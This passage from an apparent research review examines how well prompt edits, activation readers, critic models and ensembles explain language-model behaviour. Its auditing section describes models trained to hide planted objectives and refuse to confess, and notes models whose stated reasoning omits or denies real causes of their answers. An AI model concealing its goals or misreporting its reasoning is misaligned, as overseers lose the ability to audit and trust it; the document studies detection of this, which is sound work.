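3. **Investigate:** The investigator, now working as an agent that can take many steps, runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and compares the rate of the behaviour with the original rate. A separate model answers the fixed question for every response.
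4. **Verify:** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

An investigation costs $1 to $2 in fees for the investigator, not counting the cost of running the target.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a 50-line animation script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

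The other experiments narrowed the explanation down:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| `max` and `min` become `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` becomes `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` becomes `offset` | 7% |
| They become `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| They become `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment explains what each parameter really does | 73% |
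| The user asks for bugs in the function | 43% |

The investigator concluded that the two names together suggest a range, and that this expectation overrides arithmetic Gemma has just done correctly. The experiments support the claim about the names well. `Upper` and `lower` also suggest a range and produce many errors, and the surrounding script makes almost no difference.

The investigator was less careful with the request for bugs. It listed as refuted the hypothesis that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code to seem helpful. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, so avoiding criticism may be part of the cause. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and they don't use them as an answer key.

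They use the measured results instead. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard claims that fall in between. Renaming both parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true. The request for bugs changed it by 44, so they discard that claim.

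The gap between 15 and 50 points makes the labels less likely to be wrong by chance. With 30 responses per rate, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so an edit with no effect will almost never appear to change the rate by 50 points.

The method can also expose causes that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its chain of thought it gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

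### Do activation readers help predict the result of an edit?

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test tools that read activations. A predictor model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this once without a tool and again with up to five calls to one. The tools were an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. Opus couldn't edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment.

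The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, with two other predictors for comparison. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
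| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, with more tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings. The researchers had no obvious interest in this outcome, since Karvonen led the work on activation oracles and the three co-authors helped develop natural-language autoencoders.

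Opus used the tools' output. With the descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder, it reversed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to "this edit won't matter". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

One of the losses shows how this happens. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and Gemma stopped using the name when the investigator changed the default. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that the default was irrelevant. Without the descriptions, Opus had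 leaned very slightly towards the right answer.

The descriptions usually covered both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but they almost never connected the two. They included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints were common but added almost nothing to what Opus could infer from the conversation.

### Why the same tools do better on planted behaviours

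The result is surprising because similar tools have helped in auditing games, in which someone trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and others try to find it. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams found the hidden objective of a model that Marks and colleagues built in 2025. The tools in that game included sparse autoencoders.

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an agent. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained not to admit it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model, with or without an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeds if any of the ten is right.

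With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additions needed no access to activations. In one, a second model wrote many different openings and the target continued each of them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter activations helped on some models only:

| How the researchers trained the model | Average effect of tools that use activations |
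|---|---|
| On documents describing the behaviour, with weaker training against confessing | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| On conversations showing the behaviour, with weaker training against confessing | Almost none |
| Either way, with stronger training against confessing | Success fell by almost 4 points |

These figures support a more modest conclusion than that of Karvonen and colleagues, who describe the tools' benefit in such games as clear. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, although they helped in individual cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with plain-text continuation.

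Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour shows up in the activations as something out of place. If a model is hiding the word "moon", the concept may be active when nothing in the conversation relates to the moon, and an auditor only has to notice it. By contrast, the cause of Gemma's mistake about randomNum was already visible in the prompt. A tool that reports "max", "min" and "range" doesn't help, because the auditor can already see those names and needs to know whether they produced the error.

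The tasks also differ. An auditor in *AuditBench* has to discover an unknown behaviour, so a tool can help just by suggesting an idea. The predictor in the CHIVE test is given the behaviour and a possible cause, and has to judge whether the cause is real. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that suggesting ideas helps much in explaining a particular behaviour. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause, and gave Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, four cases are very few, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers.

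The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily it can be found. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. Activation oracles still identified the quirks far more easily in some versions than in others. Mixing the quirk into the developer's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, often made it harder to find.

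Accuracy fell most when a second model learned a quirk from the first model's outputs. It averaged 41.1% for the directly trained models and 16.3% for the models that learned from them. The models had only about a billion weights, so the figures may not hold for larger ones. But they suggest that some of the success in auditing games comes from traces of the training method, and a behaviour that nobody planted may leave no such traces.

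### Training a model on the results

CHIVE's claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked, in the same conversation, whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. They trained each model on roughly 40,000 claims. Opus investigated the smaller model, while the larger one investigated itself, so the larger model's improvement can't have come from copying a stronger model.

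Both models improved substantially on claims from new investigations and roughly matched Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. They also improved on planted cues, which weren't part of the training. In one test, a user described a personal conflict and added an opinion about who was in the wrong. The model gave a verdict that agreed with the user, and then had to say whether it would have answered differently without the opinion.

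| Who answered | Said "yes" when the opinion had mattered | Said "yes" when it hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% |

Qwen3-8B, which had said yes every time, began to give useful answers. Qwen3.5-397B still denied the influence in 89% of the cases where it was real. Its probabilities had become more informative than its answers, but a user normally sees only the answer. The pattern partly reversed on exam questions with planted cues, where Qwen3-8B said yes in 53% of the cases where the cue hadn't mattered, while Qwen3.5-397B detected 45% of the real influences and almost never reported an influence that wasn't there.

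Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model became better at saying when a cue had determined its answer, but the smaller one didn't improve. On new investigations, the explanations helped weak observer models predict the results of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific edits and were often wrong. Before this training, the models' explanations didn't help observers. Mayne and colleagues had found that self-explanations do help, but they tested short profiles with a few features, whereas the CHIVE conversations are long and selected for behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

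Even the successful training doesn't seem to have relied on a model's privileged access to itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, and then both on the same claims about Llama. In each case, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. Li and colleagues had found that the target did better, using the same two models but on the narrower question of whether a hint mattered. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The target's advantage may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes more data when the questions are more varied.

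### What an edit can't settle

An edit shows that a feature matters, but not how the model used it. The investigator explains the randomNum error by saying that the parameter names override Gemma's arithmetic. Gemma might instead be repeating a stock description, because most functions with parameters called `max` and `min` return values between the two. Both explanations predict that renaming the parameters will fix the error, so the experiment can't show which is right.

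Edits can also change several things at once. A user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and in 29 of 30 responses the model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson. When a fictional name replaced his, that fell to 3 of 30. The real name clearly matters, but the edit removes everything the model associates with it, so it can't show which association matters. About one in ten of Karvonen and colleagues' claims failed a filter for edits that changed more than one factor.

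A tester who changes one input at a time can easily miss redundant causes. Suppose that the older heart patient's age and his flat ST segment would each be enough for the model to answer "heart disease". Changing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so the tester will conclude that neither matters.

CHIVE's coverage is also limited. It ignores behaviour that appears in fewer than 30% of responses, so it misses rare but serious failures. What it covers also depends on what the investigator flags as odd. Before testing the tools, the researchers removed between a third and two-thirds of the claims because their cause was too vague to state. The tools did no better when the researchers put those claims back.

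Some questions about a model's behaviour can't be answered by editing its input, because no edit changes only the suspected cause. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. No phrase in the prompt corresponds to that suspicion, and rewriting the scenario to look more realistic also changes the situation the model is responding to. Activation readers would be most valuable for questions like this, where nobody can check their output by rerunning the model. Karvonen and colleagues regard their negative result as a bad sign for such cases, but the evidence is indirect because every claim they tested concerned a cause that could be edited.

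## What does a critic model's account of an answer explain?

CHIVE's investigator has to run experiments because it is looking for causes. A critic model reads an output and describes what is wrong with it, which usually takes only the question and the answer. Gemma 3 27B's mistake about `randomNum` shows how far apart the two kinds of account can be (the wording is invented):

| Account | Example | How to check it |
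|---|---|---|
| Critique | "With a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 2, the function returns 2 to 11, not 2 to 9." | Run the function |
| Causal explanation | "The model answered 2 to 9 because the parameters are called `max` and `min`." | Rename the parameters and run the model again |

The critique is true whatever led Gemma to its answer, and it is all a programmer needs to correct the text. But nobody could use it to predict that Gemma would almost stop making the mistake once the parameters were renamed `a` and `b`.

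Critiques often use causal language. A critic might write that the model "forgot to add `min`", which sounds like a reason for the error, but according to CHIVE's investigator, Gemma had just done the arithmetic correctly. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) prompts a model for the "root causes" of bugs, but these are faults in the code, not causes inside the model that wrote it.

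Correctness is also a poor guide to whether a model's stated reasoning determines its answer. *RFEval* (2026) found no reliable link between accuracy and faithfulness after controlling for differences between models and tasks (the correlation was 0.09).

### How developers build critics

The easiest critic to build is an existing model with a suitable prompt. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) gives such a prompt for reviewing a customer-service agent. The critic decides whether each step the agent took mattered to the success of the task and whether it was a mistake. If the step was a mistake, the critic writes one sentence on what was wrong and names the correct action. The prompt includes nothing about why the agent took the step.

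Some prompts require the critic to find faults. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) has the model list exactly three flaws in its own draft, to prevent empty approval. If the draft has only one flaw, the model must invent two more or list trivial ones. Missing information also causes errors. *ExComm* (2026) gives its critic a reference solution because a critic that lacks intermediate results, such as the output of a web search, tends to misjudge the work. This is only possible when somebody already has the solution.

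Developers can also train a critic on human-written critiques. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a critic trained this way at OpenAI to critique summaries of short texts. In one example, a story about a quiet king ends with the words "Minecraft Steve". The summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

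People who could see eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more faults in it than people without them. They might have just accepted complaints that sounded plausible, so the researchers also tested summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The model's critiques were still less helpful than critiques written by people.

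Human critiques are still used as training data. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people criticise video captions, and each critique must be accurate, complete and constructive. A critique could meet all three requirements without including anything about why the model made the error.

A third source is errors that people insert deliberately. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used them to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code:

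1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as a reviewer would.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered code and rates them.
4. The researchers train a reward model to predict the ratings, then train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

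The contractor knows of at least one real bug, so they can tell whether a critique has caught it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

A widely quoted result for naturally occurring bugs is less clear because two sources differ on what was compared. The paper's abstract reports that people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT.

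McAleese and colleagues warned that inserted bugs differ from the ones models produce on their own. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) shows how this difference affects critics that look for answers misquoting a table. The critics' F1 score combines the share of errors they catch with the share of their complaints that are correct. Training on real errors raised the score from 70% to 78%, and the gains carried over to other models' answers. A critic trained on synthetic errors improved most on familiar data, but got worse on financial questions and on answers from a different type of model.

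### Missed and invented faults

A critic can catch more bugs by making more complaints, but more of those complaints will then be false or trivial. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of:

score = reward model's rating + λ × number of passages criticised

A critique's score is its rating plus λ for each comment it contains. In a hypothetical example, a critique with two comments is rated 1.0 and one with five comments is rated 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the short critique scores higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. If λ is 0.3, the long one scores higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers did not know which value of λ would be best for training other models. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones, mostly because they deleted comments.

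CriticGPT also reported problems in ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless". Other reviewers checked these reports and found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critiques therefore helped people find bad answers, although most did not reveal a problem that serious.

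Later systems check the critic's complaints. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a model to verify mathematical proofs and adds a second check on the verifier's criticisms. The paper says this largely reduced invented criticisms. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier can examine. For a causal claim, the witness could be an edited prompt and the answers it produced.

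Missed faults are harder to study, because a critic can fail to state a fault that the model has in some sense detected. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by comparing two ways of choosing between a pair of answers. The first kept the answer that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. The second had the model criticise both answers and kept the one whose valid criticism people judged less serious. Choosing by the model's rating gave better answers, which suggests that the model had relevant information it did not put into its critiques. The gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Part of it may come from the method, since a single critique can leave out a flaw that another attempt would mention.

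*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in reasoning models, which can recover from a mistake planted in their chain of thought and reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake. The researchers found a direction in the models' activations associated with this behaviour, and adding it changed how well the models detected errors. A critic's failure to mention a fault is therefore weak evidence that the model computed nothing relevant to that fault.

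Critics are now in routine use. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Reviews were much better when the model could consult the whole codebase and not only the changed lines. The reactions show that developers value the comments, but they don't show which bugs the model missed, because nobody can react to a comment it didn't write.

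### Cross-examination

A critic can question the target model instead of only reading its answer. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, used this to detect false claims without looking anything up:

1. The target model makes a claim: "The Greek god of marriage is Hera."
2. An examiner model writes questions about the claim, such as who the Greek god of marriage is and whether Hera is associated with marriage.
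3. The target answers that the god is Hymenaeus and that Hera is the goddess of marriage.
4. The examiner may write follow-up questions, for up to five rounds. Here it requests more information about Hymenaeus.
5. The examiner decides whether the original claim is correct. In this case it rejects the claim.

The same model can both answer a question and critique the answer. When ChatGPT examined its own claims on PopQA, a set of factual questions, a majority vote over three examinations caught 84% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking "Are you sure?" after each claim caught only 36% of the false ones.

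Cross-examination fails when the target's errors agree with one another. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six), and said eight again when the examiner asked. In about 80% of the sampled cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the target had given false answers to the examiner's questions.

In the Hera transcript, the model may have made its error by confusing the god of marriage with the goddess. But the examiner only had to judge whether the claim was true, and nobody tested whether this confusion caused the error. Cohen and colleagues suggest that researchers could analyse such related answers to learn what makes a model err, but leave this to future work.

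*Cross-Examiner* (2025) applies the method to explanations. It takes a model's answer and explanation, and writes yes/no questions and the replies that would be consistent with that explanation. If the explanation is that a heart patient's age was decisive, a question might describe a younger man with the same results. A contradictory reply is a reason to doubt the explanation, but a consistent one is weaker evidence because a false explanation can be consistent too, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1.

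### Criticising one's own answer

If a model can find faults in answers, it might be able to correct its own. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this by having models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. Accuracy fell:

| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
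| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier researchers had reported gains from having models revise their answers, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model that was already right was never asked to revise. When the correct answers weren't used this way, GPT-3.5 replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse.

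The wording of the review prompt also mattered. When the prompt was to verify the answer and explain, Llama 2 fell only to 58.0% after one review, and GPT-4 Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in a sample of 200. Some of the decline probably came from prompts that the models treated as a sign that something was wrong.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, argue that whether a model flags its own errors depends largely on how the conversation labels them. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and then told the model to check its work. In other runs, they first repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in a memory store. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly rejected the claim in none of 30 maths problems when the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning, and in 87% when it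 also appeared as a memory. The most effective label raised the rejection rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points, in ten of twelve combinations of model and task.

The repeated copy also singles out the claim that needs checking, which helps regardless of how the copy is labelled. When the researchers put the copy in plain brackets or tags for one model, separating out the claim accounted for part of the gain and the label for the rest. In the original runs, models had often worked out the right answer without stating it, so the labels mainly changed whether they mentioned the error.

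Training can improve self-critique too. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model alternates between reasoning and judging its own reasoning. When the developers rewarded only its answers and format, it recognised 94% of its correct work but only 32% of its incorrect work. When they also rewarded its critiques, 21% of its verdicts were negative, up from 4% before any reinforcement learning and closer to the true figure of 29%. That share alone doesn't show whether the negative verdicts were correct.

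The claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper no longer holds in general for models trained to check themselves, but their warning about untrained review still seems sound. A separate critic avoids the labelling problem, although it may share the target's errors if the two models are similar. OpenAI, for example, uses the same Codex model to write code and to review it. Models may also favour their own text, which would matter most when several of them act as judges.

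### Testing critics on causes

Research on agents comes closest to testing whether critics can identify causes. When an agent fails after dozens of steps, a critic can read the record and name the step where the run went wrong. This is a causal claim if it means the run would probably have succeeded without that step.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from different points in failed runs on SWE-bench Verified to estimate V(hₜ), the probability of success given everything up to step t. If, for example, an agent still succeeds in 60% of restarts after step 11 but in only 10% after step 12, then step 12 was decisive, even if a critic picked out a clumsy edit in step 11.

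Four leading models did badly as critics. For 66% of the mistakes they labelled, the agent's chance of success did not drop at that step. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. The newest critics also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs by one agent and in all 10 by the other.

Those reports may still be good critiques. If an agent makes a real mistake and recovers from it, a critic is right to mention the mistake, though not to blame it for a later failure. Some of the labelled steps may also have been serious errors that barely lowered the chance of success because it was already near zero.

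Critics do better when researchers plant the error. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting a failure. On another benchmark with planted errors, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 identified the right step out of 30 in 59% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 57%. When they also had to name the agent responsible and the type of error, they got all three right about a quarter of the time. When they chose the wrong step, it was usually one after the error, typically 8 steps later, perhaps because the consequences were easier to see than the cause.

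Even these scores need a baseline, because a rule that picks a step by its position alone can score well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound. Training a critic on the causes of failures does seem to help. *AgenTracer* trained a small critic on failures labelled by replaying altered runs and injecting faults, and the critic outperformed much larger general models on an older benchmark.

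Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished record can't show what caused a failure and what merely accompanied it. They would require either a rerun with the supposed cause altered or a method validated against such reruns. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns the agent and attributes the failure to a step if at least one replacement for that step turns failure into success. This standard is loose, since a very helpful replacement could rescue a run even if the original step wasn't a mistake. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead has the same agent generate the step again and measures how the outcomes change, but its validation used only synthetic cases.

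All of this concerns which step made the run fail. Why the model took that step is a separate question. Similarly, the wrong range in Gemma's answer could make a program fail, but the failure wouldn't explain why Gemma wrote that range.

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) comes closer to addressing that question. A model criticises and rewrites its own explanation, and the researchers then apply Atanasova and colleagues' inserted-word test. The test uses evidence about what influenced the answer, but it scores the finished explanation, not the critique that shaped it.

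CHIVE's measured results would allow a direct test of a critic's explanations. A critic could read Gemma's answer about `randomNum`, state what led to the mistake, and get credit only if its account correctly predicted the effect of renaming the parameters. That would be harder than the task Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, which only had to judge causes that someone else had proposed.

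## Do several models together give better explanations than one?

A critic or explainer that works alone can make a mistake that nobody notices. An ensemble combines several models, or several samples from one model, in the hope that they will correct one another. Mayne and colleagues, for example, averaged the predictions of five observer models so that their results wouldn't depend on any single one. There are four common designs, shown here with the older heart patient:

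| Design | Example |
|---|---|
| Many samples from one model | One explainer explains the diagnosis ten times, and a program keeps the most common reason. |
| Panel from different families | Claude, GPT and Gemini models each give a reason, and a program counts the votes. |
| Different roles | One model proposes a reason, another uses it to predict the target's other answers, and a third revises it after reading the errors. |
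| Debate | One model argues that age was decisive, another argues for the ST segment, and a judge decides. |

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five critics each judge whether an explanation is true, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time. If the critics always err together, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the four extra critics add cost without improving accuracy.

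Real panels fall somewhere in between. If the five critics act as a single critic on half of the cases and independently on the other half, the majority is right about 77% of the time. Adding more critics of the same kind can't raise this above 85%, because they don't help on the cases where they all act as a single critic.

Voting among independent critics lowers accuracy when each critic is wrong more often than right. If five critics are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time. Critics could easily be wrong this often when judging explanations. When a target model has relied on something odd, such as the order of a list, most critics may choose the same sensible-sounding but wrong reason.

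### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in a collection of 349 models, where chance would produce 13%. In a second collection, of 71 models, the figure was 60%, against 33% by chance.

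Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. A panel of the best models from different developers is therefore probably less diverse than it looks.

Even a unanimous vote among models can be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did.

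Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't show how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of shared wrong answers by the number of cases in which at least one model is wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, both fail on 10 of them, and they give the same wrong answer on 6. Kim and colleagues' rate is 6/10, or 60%, while the other measure gives 6/30, or 20%. The second rate is lower because its denominator includes the 20 questions that only one model got wrong, where a second model would at least have raised a doubt.

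### Ten samples and a critic

Morandi (2026), in *RTLC*, tested a design that needs only one model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to judge which of two answers was correct, for 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons with verified solutions. The method has three stages:

1. A prompt tells the model to explain the topic to a beginner, look for gaps in its explanation and then simplify it.
2. The model produces ten separate verdicts, each with its reasoning.
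3. The same model reads all ten, compares their strengths and weaknesses, and gives a final verdict.

| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one verdict | 64.6% |
| Teaching prompt, one verdict | 74.0% |
| Teaching prompt, majority of ten | 77.7% |
| Teaching prompt, critic reads all ten | 78.6% |

Most of the gain came from the prompt. The critic added 0.9 points over a simple vote, or three pairs in 350. But Morandi also reports that the critic and the majority disagreed on 24 pairs, and that the critic was right on 18 and the majority on 6. That would be a net gain of 12 pairs, or 3.4 points. About five of the critic's replies were unreadable and counted as wrong, too few to explain the nine-pair difference. At least one of the figures seems to be mistaken, so the critic's contribution is uncertain.

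Morandi derives a lower bound on the accuracy of such a system. Let p be the chance that one candidate is right, N the number of candidates, and q the chance that the critic gives the right verdict when at least one candidate is right. If the candidates' errors are independent, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so:

accuracy ≥ q × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

With p = 0.74 and N = 10, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1.4 in a million. The bound is then practically equal to q, so raising it would take a better critic rather than more candidates.

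But ten samples from one model are not independent, as Morandi acknowledges. They share weights and a prompt and differ only in the random choice of tokens, so a bias in the model is likely to affect all ten. Morandi read the 75 pairs that the full method got wrong. In about a quarter, one of the answers was a program that stored the expected outputs instead of computing them, and all ten samples missed this. In another quarter, the samples shared a bias towards the longer or more polished answer.

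Together these make up roughly 37 pairs in which no candidate was right. If the errors were independent, the expected number in 350 pairs would be 0.0005. On these rough figures, the critic chose correctly in about 88% of the pairs that had a right candidate, and about half of the failures occurred because no candidate was right. Candidates from different models might therefore help more than the bound suggests. Morandi proposes this but did not test it.

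The experiment concerns judgements about which answer is correct, not explanations of why a model wrote the wrong one. The formula also applies to explanations, but the critic is sometimes unnecessary there. If several explainers each propose a cause that a tester can edit, the tester can rerun the target with each edit, much as Randl and colleagues did with their sampled counterfactuals. The rerun replaces the critic and makes q close to 1, so only one explainer has to be right. Testing every suggestion also keeps the unusual ones that a vote would discard.

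### Weighing the critics

A panel can also give some members more say than others. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, had four critics mark the false passages in solutions to maths problems. Each token's score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄

Here aₖ is the share of critic k's repeated critiques that marked the token, and the weights add up to 1. In a plain average, every weight is 0.25. The alternative is to learn the weights that bring the scores closest to the reference labels on a small set of solutions. The table gives F1 scores for finding the false passages.

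| Panel | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | 70.0 | 78.8 |
| The same two and QwQ-32B | 66.8 | 78.8 |
| The same three and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion weights | 60.2 | 78.2 |

With equal weights, the panel got worse as weaker critics joined. The critics rarely marked correct text, so their main fault was missing errors. A token counts as false only if its score is above 0.5. If GPT-4.1 and o4-mini mark a false step every time and the other two never do, the average is exactly 0.5 and the panel misses the error. If o4-mini has a weight of 0.6, its marks alone put the score above 0.5 and the panel catches the error.

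Learned weights made the weaker critics almost harmless. Those critics may also have helped, because a small detector trained on the weighted panel's labels did better than one trained only on labels from o4-mini, the strongest critic.

The reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3, which are OpenAI models, like the two strongest critics. The learned weights may therefore partly favour critics that make the same mistakes as other OpenAI models. Human raters rated the maths labels 4.63 out of 5, which makes a large distortion less likely.

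Like Morandi's experiment, this one tests judgements, here about where a solution goes wrong. Learning weights for explanations of behaviour would require cases with known causes, such as the edits CHIVE has already tested.

### Agents with different roles

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) combines explanations with a system called RashomonLLM, in which one model plays three roles in a loop. An explanation agent reads records and writes rules that explain the outcomes. For bank customers, one rule might be that new customers with a high balance are more likely to leave. A prediction agent applies the rules, and a reflection agent reads the prediction errors and revises the instructions for writing explanations.

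The loop runs many times from differently worded prompts, and each round hides a random fifth of the features so that the explanations don't all depend on the same ones. A model then splits the finished explanations into single claims and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

| Version | Correct predictions about bank customers |
|---|---|
| Full system | 92.1% |
| Predictions without explanations | 90.3% |
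| Explanations without the reflection agent | 83.8% |
| All three agents, one pass only | 73.6% |

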